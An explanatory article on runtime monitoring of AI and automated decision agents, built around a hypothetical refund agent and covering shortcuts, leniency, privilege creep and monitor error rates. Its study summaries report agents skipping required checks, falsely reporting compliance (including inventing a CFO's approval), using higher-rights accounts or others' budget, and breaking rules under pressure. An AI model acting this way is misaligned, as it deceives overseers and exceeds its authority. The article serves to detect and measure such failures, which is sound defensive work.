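# Runtime monitoring of automated decision systems: detecting shortcuts, lenient decisions and privilege creep, and measuring the monitor's errors

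## What a runtime monitor sees and what it can report

Runtime monitoring checks a software system as it handles real cases, and raises an alarm or stops an action when the system breaks its rules. Its theory comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrast it with model checking, which examines every possible run of a mathematical model in advance. Runtime verification examines the runs that actually happen and does not need a complete model, so it suits systems whose internals nobody can fully inspect.

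Many automated decision systems are like this. An automated decision system is software, with or without a learned model, that decides cases or takes actions with little or no human review of each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples. A decision can be effectively automated even when a person signs off on it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends treating a system as if it ran on its own when operators rely on it that heavily.

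An automated decision system can gradually develop three kinds of failure without crashing, while still appearing to run well. It can skip steps under pressure, apply its standards more leniently, or gain more privileges than its task needs.

### A refund agent and its trace

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent, here a language model that can operate other software, to decide 500 refund requests a day. On average, 80% of the requests are valid, so the agent should approve 400 a day and refuse 100. Before it pays a refund, the agent must check the order record and the refund policy, and the payment must stay under a fixed limit. The agent has its own credential for the payment system, and no employee reviews a case before the money is sent.

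The trace of a case is the ordered record of what the system read, called, decided and did. An ordinary refund might produce six events: request received, order record read, policy read, refund approved, payment sent, customer informed. A runtime monitor is a separate process that reads these events and returns a verdict, an estimate or an alarm. It can work online, during the run, or offline, on recorded runs. Perotti and Boella (2013) count both as monitoring in *RuleRunner technical report*.

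### Verdicts, and why some stay open

A monitor can return "inconclusive" as well as yes or no. For example, a rule may require the agent to read the order record before it pays. After the events "request received" and "policy read", the agent has neither kept nor broken the rule, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive". If "payment sent" comes next, the verdict becomes "violated", and no later event can change it.

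Other rules cannot be proved broken by any finite series of events. Suppose the shop requires that every refused customer eventually receive a reason. However long the customer has waited, the message could still arrive tomorrow. The shop has to add a deadline, say 48 hours, before a monitor can detect a violation. A verdict that is still open may be settled by later events, or it may stay open for good. The monitors in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) can return "yes", "no" or "end", where "end" means that the monitor has stopped without reaching a conclusion.

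A harder limit comes from events that the monitor cannot observe. Bollig gives an example of a system in which a faulty run and a sound run produce the same visible events, so no monitor can tell them apart. In a second example, the fault always shows up eventually, but the delay has no upper bound. The shop has counterparts to both. For example, if the agent checks the policy only inside the model's own processing, and the check leaves no event, then cases with and without the check look the same to the monitor. The remedy is to rebuild the step so that it produces a visible event, such as a query to a separate policy service.

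Missing events therefore need careful reading. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, a conceptual draft without test results, sorts each required step into four states:

- *Observed*: a matching event is on record.
- *Unobserved*: the recording worked, but no matching event appeared.
- *Violated*: the evidence establishes the contrary of what the rule requires.
- *Unknown*: the recording had a gap, or the evidence does not settle the matter.

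Brömme insists that even "unobserved" does not prove that the step never happened. That seems logically right but a little too cautious in practice, because a shop whose recording worked has good reason to investigate the case. "Unknown" calls for fixing the recording instead. The draft also defines the ratio of observed steps to steps due so far. A refund with the order check and the limit check on record, but no policy check, scores 2/3 whether the agent skipped the policy check or the logging server was down. Brömme therefore wants the unknown cases reported separately.

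Some monitors report how confident they are in a verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events. It always reports true or false, along with a number for how strongly the run so far supports that verdict. Estimates also suit questions about many cases at once, such as what share of invalid requests the agent approved this week.

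### Before the action or after it

A monitor in the narrow sense only observes. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) states that a verification monitor does not influence or change the program's execution. A gate, by contrast, evaluates an action before the system carries it out and can block it.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a strict version for AI agents. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the action goes ahead only if every check returns pass. An "unknown" therefore blocks the action, and a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another.

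The choice between a gate and a monitor that reads finished cases depends mostly on time and evidence. A gate on the refund agent can stop a payment before it leaves, but it has to decide immediately from an incomplete trace, and each wrongful block delays a customer who was owed a refund. A monitor that reads finished cases has the whole trace and perhaps later evidence, such as a returned parcel that turns out to be empty, but by then the shop has already paid. The payment limit belongs in a gate because the check only compares two numbers and gives an immediate answer. A gradual loosening of standards can't be detected from a single payment, so checking for it belongs in the monitor.

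Neither design can catch a fault it has no detector for. Zabolotnii tested the all-must-pass gate on 124 artificial coding cases, written blind by another vendor's model. Of the 79 cases with a planted fault, the gate let 35 through. So did a rival rule that added up weighted risk scores, which Zabolotnii had tuned in hindsight on earlier cases. The cases are synthetic and come from one domain, so the 44% miss rate should not be generalized. But the explanation applies generally, because changing how a gate combines its detectors cannot make up for a missing one.

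### Process, outcomes and authority

What, then, should the detectors cover? For the three slow failures there are three separate things to watch.

The *process* consists of the steps that ran and their order. It fails when the system takes a shortcut, which means skipping or faking a step that the decision procedure requires, whether or not the outcome is right. For example, the refund agent takes a shortcut when it pays without opening the order record, even if the customer was owed the money.

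The *outcomes* are the decisions themselves. Leniency is a shift in the acceptance standard, so that the system accepts more of the cases it should refuse than it did before. A lenient refund agent may read every record and consult every policy, and still approve a return that came in ten days late.

*Authority* is what the system could do, whether or not it does it. Reachable authority is everything the system can do now through its active permissions, credentials and delegations. Privilege creep is the growth of reachable authority beyond what the current task needs. For example, someone may have raised an agent's payment limit for the holiday season and never lowered it, or given it permission to edit customer addresses for a project that has since ended. If the agent has not used the extra authority, its traces and decisions are unchanged, so a monitor has to read the permission settings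 to find the change.

Each failure can occur without the other two, so a monitor for one cannot replace monitors for the others. Practitioners have not agreed on this division or any other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses this material to define six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A skipped policy check could fall under functionality or compliance, and a credential that has accumulated too many permissions could fall under security or compliance. Workshop participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

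### Why an error log or an accuracy dashboard shows none of this

An error log collects crashes, timeouts and rejected calls. A shortcut produces none of these and may even shorten the log, since a call that the agent never makes cannot time out. A lenient approval is a well-formed transaction, and a credential with too many rights works normally, so neither appears in the log.

Dashboards can also miss shortcuts and gradual degradation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* lists prediction accuracy, response times, the make-up of inputs and outputs, and use of computing resources as the metrics production monitoring usually tracks. The same guide warns that gradual degradation may stay within the normal range of every metric. Skipping steps would, if anything, shorten response times, which would look like an improvement.

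Success scores can hide procedural violations, as Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) show in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three language models as customer-service agents on τ-bench, a test that simulates airline and retail customers and scores whether the agent completed the task. An agent that completes the task by bypassing authorization gets the same score as one that follows every step. When the researchers also checked the agents' conduct, they found violations in 27–78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the domain. The models attempted each task four times, and none succeeded all four times without a violation on more than 24% of tasks.

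These figures call for some caution. GPT-5 judged the conduct, including its own, though the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand. "Violation" also includes conduct other than shortcuts, such as telling a customer about a policy that does not exist. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. However, the flaw in the score does not depend on the model.

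An agent can become much more lenient with little change in its accuracy when wrongful approvals are a small share of its decisions. Suppose the refund agent approves all 400 valid requests and wrongly approves 5 of the 100 invalid ones, for an accuracy of 99%. Some months later, it wrongly approves 15. Wrongful payments have tripled, but accuracy has fallen only to 97% and the approval rate has risen only from 81% to 83%. Even this small drop in accuracy is visible only if somebody knows which requests were invalid. Customers complain when they are denied a valid refund but seldom when they receive an undeserved one, so a shop that learned of errors only from complaints would keep reporting 100% accuracy.

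### The two-by-two table

Monitors also make mistakes, which one table can define. In an invented example, a monitor looks for refund cases that the agent decided without checking the policy. Over ten days, the agent decides 5,000 cases and skips the check in 100 of them.

| | Violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 245 | 335 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 4,655 | 4,665 |
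| **Total** | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Four quantities follow:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real violations: 100/5,000, or 2%.
- The *miss rate* (or false negative rate) is the share of real violations that the monitor does not flag: 10/100, or 10%.
- The *false alarm rate* (or false positive rate) is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags: 245/4,900, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real violations: 90/335, or about 27%.

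People often confuse the last two. A false alarm rate of 5% sounds as if one alarm in twenty were false, but here 73% of the alarms are false, because acceptable cases outnumber violations by 49 to 1. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the relation is

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If the shop repairs its agent and the base rate falls to 0.2%, the monitor's precision drops to about 3.5%, even with the same two error rates. Reviewers would open about 29 cases for each violation they find. A stricter alarm threshold would save them some of this work, but the monitor would usually miss more violations.

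The base rate depends on what counts as a violation. The 20% of refund requests that are invalid can't serve as the base rate, because the agent commits no violation when it properly refuses an invalid request, and it does commit one when it skips a policy check on a valid request. Each failure therefore needs its own table, and a single refund is the wrong unit for two of them. The table for leniency might count weeks, since leniency is a property of many decisions, and the table for privilege creep might count credentials, since privilege creep is a property of the agent's permissions.

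A monitor's error rates also depend on how inconclusive verdicts are counted. If a logging outage leaves the monitor without a verdict on 100 of the 4,655 acceptable, unflagged cases, a gate that blocks on "unknown" in effect flags them, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%. An after-the-fact monitor that skips those cases still has a 5% false alarm rate, but it misses any violation that happened during the outage. A published error rate is hard to interpret unless the publisher states how inconclusive verdicts were counted.

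In real use, nobody knows the values in the "not flagged" row because nobody reviews those cases. Estimating them requires deliberate sampling, and the NIST workshops suggest that few people do this. Rao and colleagues report that one participant called measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12). It also requires their providers to have a post-market monitoring system that collects and reviews evidence on how the AI performs in use (Article 72). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the high-risk requirements, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The European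 Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only after a significant change in design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

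## Shortcuts taken under load

A shortcut is a skipped or faked step, so detecting one requires a written procedure to compare the system's work against. The speed of the decision does not matter, and there is no need to show intent.

Load is demand on the system relative to its capacity. It can come from a long queue, a deadline, a target, or a cap on time or computing per case. Software does not get tired and hurry as people do under load, so a backlog of refund requests can change an agent's behavior only through something that reaches the agent, such as a call that times out, a lower step limit, an instruction to be quick, or a target it cannot meet. A monitor should record these as well as queue length.

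### What is and is not a shortcut

An efficiency improvement makes a required step faster without removing it. If the shop moves its order records to a faster database, the refund agent decides sooner but still completes every required step.

Declared triage changes the procedure. For example, the shop may decide that refunds under 20 euros need no policy check whenever more than 200 requests are waiting. An agent that follows this rule takes no shortcut, because the procedure no longer requires the check in those cases. But someone with authority over the procedure must adopt the rule in advance, and the trace must record when it applied. If the agent starts skipping the check on its own, each skipped check is a shortcut, however sensible the rule might be.

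A plain error is a required step done badly, such as when an agent opens the policy but misreads a 30-day return window as 60 days. Load may increase both errors and shortcuts. Clearer policy text would fix the misreading but wouldn't help an agent that never opens the policy.

If the agent made a payment in four seconds without opening the order record, that is a problem even if the payment was correct. 80% of the shop's requests are valid, so an agent that approved everything unread would be right 400 times a day, but it would also pay out on all 100 invalid requests.

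An agent may skip a check because the answer is already on file, which is risky if the answer could have changed. The refund policy stays the same for months, so the procedure can reasonably let the agent reuse a reading from that morning. The order record changes with every refund, so an hour-old copy will not show a payment the agent has made since, and reusing it could lead the agent to pay twice. A workable rule is that reuse counts as doing the step if the procedure permits it, the stored answer is younger than a stated age, and the trace points to the earlier reading, which a monitor needs to distinguish reuse from omission.

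The hardest shortcut to detect is when the agent runs a check but ignores the result. If the policy service replies after the agent has approved the refund, the order of events shows that the agent didn't wait for the answer. When the reply arrives in time, the trace can't show whether the agent used it, because a tool's reply normally enters a language model's input automatically and no event records what the model does with it. The shop can instead test whether the check influences decisions. It copies 200 finished cases, changes one fact in each order record so that the correct decision flips, and runs the agent on the copies with payments disabled. One unchanged decision could be an ordinary error, but if the agent approves the altered cases as often as the originals, the check is not influencing its decisions.

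### Checking a trace against the procedure

The basic method compares each trace with the list of steps that were due. For the refund agent it works as follows:

1. Write down every required step, when it is due, and any exceptions. The refund agent has three, all due before payment: the order check, the policy check and the limit check.
2. Define which event proves each step, including its details. The order record must belong to the order in question, and the policy must be the version in force.
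3. When a payment appears in the trace, look backward for each due step.
4. Set aside the cases in which the recording had a gap.
5. Calculate the completion rate separately for each step.

Five invented cases illustrate the results:

| Case | Events before the payment | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Order read, policy read, limit checked | Complete |
| B | Order read, limit checked | Policy check missing |
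| C | Order read, limit checked (policy read after payment) | Policy check too late to count |
| D | Another customer's order read, policy read, limit checked | Wrong record, probably a plain error |
| E | Order read, gap in the log, limit checked | Unknown |

The fifth instruction matters because an average over all steps can hide a low completion rate for one of them. In the earlier example, the agent skipped the policy check in 100 of 5,000 cases. If each case requires three steps, the overall completion rate is 99.3%, but the rate for the policy check is 98%. The method also checks each case separately, so it would miss several agents jointly exceeding a payment cap.

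The events have to come from the tools and services, not from the agent's own account of its work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. A language model reviewed a sample of 178 violations and found that in 60 of them the agent's final report falsely claimed that it had complied. In one run, a regulatory filing still needed the chief financial officer's signature. The agent added a note falsely saying that he had approved it by email, then submitted the filing. A monitor that accepted any approval note as proof would have passed this case, whereas one that queried the signing system would have detected the missing signature.

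### Why a fall in handling time proves nothing alone

Handling time is the cheapest signal to collect. It is also easy to misread. Suppose the refund agent takes 40 seconds per case on average: 8 seconds to read the order record, 10 to check the policy, and 22 for everything else. One week the average drops to 35 seconds. At least three explanations fit:

- The shop has a faster database, and reading the order record now takes 3 seconds instead of 8.
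- The cases have become easier. Simple requests take 30 seconds and complicated ones 60, and the share of complicated requests has fallen from a third to a sixth.
- The agent skips the 10-second policy check in half of its cases.

All three explanations give exactly 35 seconds, but only the third involves a shortcut. Counting the queries the agent makes for evidence distinguishes it from the other two. With 500 cases a day, the policy service should receive 500 queries, as it does under the first two explanations. Under the third, it receives 250. Timing each step separately would also help, because it would show whether the time was saved in the database call, the complicated cases or the policy check.

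Shortcuts can also occur when the work takes longer. When Lee and colleagues instructed agents to keep going until the task was done, the agents broke more rules and made more tool calls, with the median rising from 22 to 41 per run. Many had tried the normal route first, found it blocked, and looked for another. A dashboard that treated short handling times as a warning sign would have been misleading here.

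Evidence counts are also limited, because somebody has to know how much reading the task requires. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten language models in simulated public offices, including a hospital ward-planning team and a city budget team. When asked for a short summary of the files in the directory, the agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the office's records in only 50.0%. Many agents therefore summarized records they had not opened. With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something in only 18.7%.

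The summary instruction did not explicitly require the agents to open every file, so not every unread record should be called a shortcut. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are also fairly old. But these agents left records unread without being under any load. An operator who measures shortcuts only in busy periods will attribute all omitted work to load, even though some of it would have been omitted anyway.

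### Comparing busy and quiet hours

To test whether the agent skips more steps under load, the shop can group its cases by the load at the moment of decision and compare step completion. Suppose that, of the 5,000 cases with 100 missing policy checks, 3,000 arrived in quiet hours and 2,000 in busy hours, and the agent skipped the check in 30 of the quiet cases and 70 of the busy ones. The skip rate is then 1% in quiet hours and 3.5% in busy hours. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.4 if the cases are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

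The mix of cases is a more likely explanation. Suppose the agent skips the policy check in 5% of electronics returns and 0.5% of clothing returns, whatever the load. If electronics make up a ninth of the quiet cases and two thirds of the busy ones, the overall skip rate is 1% in quiet periods and 3.5% in busy ones. The shop therefore has to compare quiet and busy periods separately for electronics and clothing. Better still, it can send a random share of requests to a queue with no time limits, so that time pressure is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

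The monitor's own errors distort the comparison as well. In practice the shop sees flagged cases and not true skips. The monitor in the earlier example misses 10% of violations and flags 5% of acceptable cases. It would flag about 5.9% of the quiet cases and 8.0% of the busy ones, so a skip rate that is 3.5 times as high looks only about 1.4 times as high. With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

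observed difference = true difference × (1 − *m* − *f*).

Here the factor is 0.85, which turns a true difference of 2.5 points into a measured difference of about 2.1. Dividing by 0.85 recovers the true difference only if the monitor's error rates are the same in both periods. They may differ if, for example, the logging server drops events under heavy traffic, which makes completed checks look skipped. If that raised the false alarm rate in busy hours from 5% to about 7.1%, the monitor would show nearly the same 2.1-point difference even though the agent skipped no more checks than usual. The shop should test its logging under load before drawing conclusions about its agent.

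### Running the same case without the pressure

A rerun avoids the case-mix problem because it uses the same case twice. The shop copies the request, the order record and the policy as they stood at the time, disables real payments, and removes the deadline or target. It then runs the agent again and checks which steps the agent completes.

Rerunning only the cases that went wrong can make load look like the cause of skipped checks when it isn't. Suppose the agent skips the policy check at random in 2% of cases, regardless of load. If the shop reruns only the 100 cases in which the agent skipped the check, this time without load, it will find about two skips and may conclude that load caused the other 98. Each case therefore needs reruns both with and without load, and the selection should include cases in which nothing went wrong.

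Lee and colleagues used this matched design with 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Every model attempted the same 194 tasks with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task, plus automatic messages that sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Under pressure, violations rose from 32.2% to 43.6% on average when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the same rule in the request. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the increase.

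The pairs also show that single runs are noisy. In 439 pairs, the agent broke the rule only under pressure, but the published rates imply that in roughly 85 others it broke the rule only without the pressure. A single rerun therefore can't establish why a particular case went wrong, although several hundred can establish an average effect. The averages also hide large differences between models. Without the added pressure, six of the models broke document rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six in at most 6.2%.

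### Which pressures matter

The clearest evidence concerns tasks in which the official route is blocked. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. In the cloud task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it was to submit a job from an account with more rights, which overlaps with privilege creep. Each task had eight versions to compare conditions such as monitoring, stakes and permission, and each model attempted every version three times. Software checked the resulting files and accounts, and recorded separately whether the model had tried the official route, finished the task and used the shortcut.

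The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They did so in 4 of 210 runs in the standard version and in 37 of 210 when the official route was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. A review of the traces confirmed 83 of the shortcuts, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The experiment did not include a version in which the official route was slow rather than blocked, although load more often slows services than blocks them.

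An unreachable target can have the same effect as a blocked route. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on economic decisions over 30 periods. The performance target became harder every ten periods, except in a matched control, where it stayed at its first level. In an investment task that limited how much the agents could put into one asset, all eight complied for the first ten periods. The return target then rose beyond what a permitted trade could deliver, and the average violation rate rose to 87.5% over the next ten, while the control stayed at 0%. In a hiring task, the cost target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models then paid illegal wages in some or all of their decisions.

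These agents broke limits rather than skipping steps, so the percentages do not transfer to shortcuts, but the timing is useful for designing a monitor. Compliance collapsed within one phase because the target jumped, and a monitor that waited for a gradual trend would have noticed too late. A monitor should therefore compare cases immediately before and after every change of target. The experiment doesn't show whether a demanding but achievable target would have had any effect, since the violations began only when honest work could no longer succeed.

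Adding urgency to such a deadlock seems to make agents more likely to break rules. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents strict rules and tasks that tempted them to break those rules. One agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Facing the same deadlock without the urgency, the agent refused. Across all tasks, GPT-4o's average rule adherence fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Adherence still fell, from 0.709 to 0.529, when GPT-4o was asked to criticize its own plan first.

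Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse because capable models write better excuses, which acknowledge the rule and then give reasons for breaking it in this case. Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o scored the excuses, including its own, and Llama 3 70B had a fairly high excuse score but the smallest drop in adherence of the five models. The models are also old. Still, the Tokyo case is a good reason for a monitor not to accept a well-argued exception in place of the missing step.

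*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. In contrast to the results above, no model made the change in 1,260 conversations in which simulated users without valid verification kept repeating their demand. One small model, Ministral 3B, did give in to 36% of claims of authority. The slightly larger Ministral 8B faked the step with 20.0% of properly verified users, telling them it had made the change when it had not.

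The most plausible reason that insistence achieved nothing here, when pressure worked elsewhere, is that these agents had honest alternatives. They could decline, send a verification code or pass the case to a human, and no target counted against them if they did. Ling and colleagues found a similar contrast in separate one-off tests. None of the eight models complied when a user openly asked for a trade above the investment limit. When the models had only a return target and nobody asked them to break the limit, two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of their trades. For the refund agent, this suggests that the shop's own targets are a greater danger than pushy customers.

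The prominence of the rule may also explain the difference. The verification rule was in the support agents' instructions, and the system reported the user's status at the start of each conversation. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that agents follow such prominent rules far more often than rules in a document. None of the studies varied the length of a queue. They also used different models and tasks, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

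The shop can act on both explanations. If the full procedure takes 40 seconds and management demands an average of 35, the agent can meet the target only by cutting part of the procedure, so the monitor should flag the target itself. The agent also needs a permitted way to report that it is stuck. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle. A reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts equally well.

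### When people skip the review

Human reviewers can also skip steps, either because they tire or because the software makes it easy. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported on PXDX, a review system at the US health insurer Cigna that let company doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, repeats a former Cigna doctor's statement that it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

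Insurance laws required a doctor to review a claim before the company rejected it for medical reasons. These times are shorter than any plausible review, so they are informative on their own, unlike the fall from 40 to 35 seconds at the shop. A very short time can sometimes prove that a reviewer did not read a file, though a longer one can't prove that he did. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials amount to 100 hours of work. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have left him about 44 seconds for each even if he had worked around the clock.

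Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica, which published the investigation with The Capitol Forum, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was used to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. If the doctors did skip required reviews, load may not have been the cause. Cigna had introduced the system more than a decade earlier, so skipping reviews would have been part of the design, and a comparison of busy and quiet periods might have found no difference.

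The courts have not settled the matter. The lawsuit dates from July 2023, according to Law360's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al* (2023). In spring 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let the claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff, leaving two. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties asked for more time. They were still gathering evidence and had not finished arguing whether the case could proceed as a class action.

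Patent examination offers better evidence on time pressure itself. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners at the US patent office through promotions that reduced their time per application. After promotion, the examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotion changes more than the time allowance, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. But because the study followed the same examiners over time, the results can't simply reflect differences between examiners who had more time and those who had less.

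Skipped scrutiny was thus associated with more approvals at the patent office and, if the reporting is right, with mass refusals at Cigna. This is probably because a patent examiner has to find grounds for a rejection, whereas a Cigna doctor could reject a batch of claims with a click. A refund agent that must find a reason to refuse will tend to pay when it skips its checks, so its shortcuts will show up as leniency.

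## Lenient decisions

An agent can complete every check and still become lenient, meaning that its acceptance standard shifts. Measuring the shift requires a reference point, which can be the system's own earlier decisions or the standard that trained human reviewers apply to the same cases. If a system was too generous from its first day, its decisions will match its earlier ones, so only a comparison with human reviewers will reveal the leniency.

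### Changes that look like leniency

Poorer discrimination means the agent has become worse at telling valid requests from invalid ones. If a software update garbles some dates in the order records, the agent will approve some late returns and refuse some on-time ones. Stricter instructions would not help, because the errors come from the records rather than the agent's standard. A lower standard and poorer discrimination can also occur together. The patent examiners who granted more applications when they had less time may have lowered their standard, become worse at spotting weak applications, or both.

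Lawful discretion is a choice that the rules leave to the decider. Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent extend the 30-day return window by up to five days for regular customers. On day 33, the agent may approve or refuse a regular customer's return, and neither decision is an error. If it grants the extension in 10% of eligible cases in spring and 60% in autumn, it has not become lenient in the sense used here, because it accepts nothing that it should refuse. The shop would still want to know about the change, because its costs have risen without anyone approving the increase. A monitor should therefore count discretionary cases separately. It should also separately count cases decided under a declared change of policy, such as a longer return window at Christmas, because the change redefines which requests are valid.

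The cases may also change. If the shop explains its rules more clearly on the return form, fewer customers will send invalid requests, and the approval rate will rise even though the agent decides as before.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, distinguishes a change in how strict an agent is from a decline in its ability to tell valid requests from invalid ones. It models the agent as scoring each request on how valid it looks and approving every request above a threshold. Valid requests score higher on average than invalid ones, but the two sets of scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors.

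*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, gives the standard formulas. With *H* for the share of valid requests that the agent accepts and *F* for the share of invalid requests that it accepts,

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the average scores of valid and invalid requests. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative *c* means the threshold is on the lenient side of the midpoint. Psychologists call *F* the false alarm rate, but here it measures the agent's errors, not the monitor's.

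Suppose the refund agent at first accepts 95% of valid requests and 10% of invalid ones. Its threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations below the average valid request and 1.28 above the average invalid one. The averages are 2.93 apart, and the threshold is 0.18 below their midpoint, so *d'* = 2.93 and *c* = −0.18. Months later, the agent accepts 98% of valid requests and 20% of invalid ones. Now *d'* = 2.90 and *c* = −0.61. The agent can tell the two kinds of request apart almost as well as before, but it approves refunds on much weaker evidence.

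The sign of *c* depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that oversee other systems, counts the correct rejection of an error as a hit, so a more negative *c* means the model rejects more readily. Comparing published values of *c* therefore requires checking how each paper defines a hit.

The formulas also assume that the scores of valid and invalid requests are equally spread out. They can't be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count before calculating the rates.

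A single change to the system can shift both its sensitivity and its criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models in 168,000 trials to see whether temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the criterion. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased sensitivity, partly because temperature changes the answer itself and not just the confidence in it. An operator who adjusts a model's settings should therefore measure *H* and *F* again.

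### What an approval-rate alarm can show

The approval rate is easy to monitor because it can be calculated without knowing which requests were valid. In the example, it rises from 78% to 82.4% when the agent becomes more lenient. But it would rise by the same amount if the agent did not change and the share of valid requests rose from 80% to 85.2%. The table compares these two cases, at 500 requests a day, with a third in which the agent becomes worse at telling valid requests from invalid ones.

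| | At first | More lenient | More valid requests | Poorer discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid requests** | 400 | 400 | 426 | 400 |
| **Valid requests accepted** | 95% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| **Invalid requests accepted** | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| ***d'*** | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.12 |
| ***c*** | −0.18 | −0.61 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| **Approval rate** | 78% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 76% |
| **Wrongful approvals a day** | 10 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
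| **Share of approvals that are wrongful** | 2.6% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| **Share of refusals that are wrongful** | 18% | 9% | 24% | 33% |

An approval rate of 82.4% can thus accompany either twice as many wrongful approvals as before or fewer than before. With poorer discrimination, wrongful approvals double while the approval rate falls, so an alarm triggered only by a rise would miss the change. It could also miss leniency if customers learned that the agent had become lenient and sent more invalid requests. If the valid share fell to 74.4%, the lenient agent would approve 78% of requests, the same rate as at the start.

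Accuracy fell slightly in the earlier example of a lenient agent, but here it rises from 94% to 94.4%, because the agent wrongly refuses 12 fewer customers a day and wrongly pays only 10 more. A shop that cares more about angry customers than about lost money might prefer the new standard. But the shop should make that choice itself, and it would probably choose differently for goods worth 2,000 euros.

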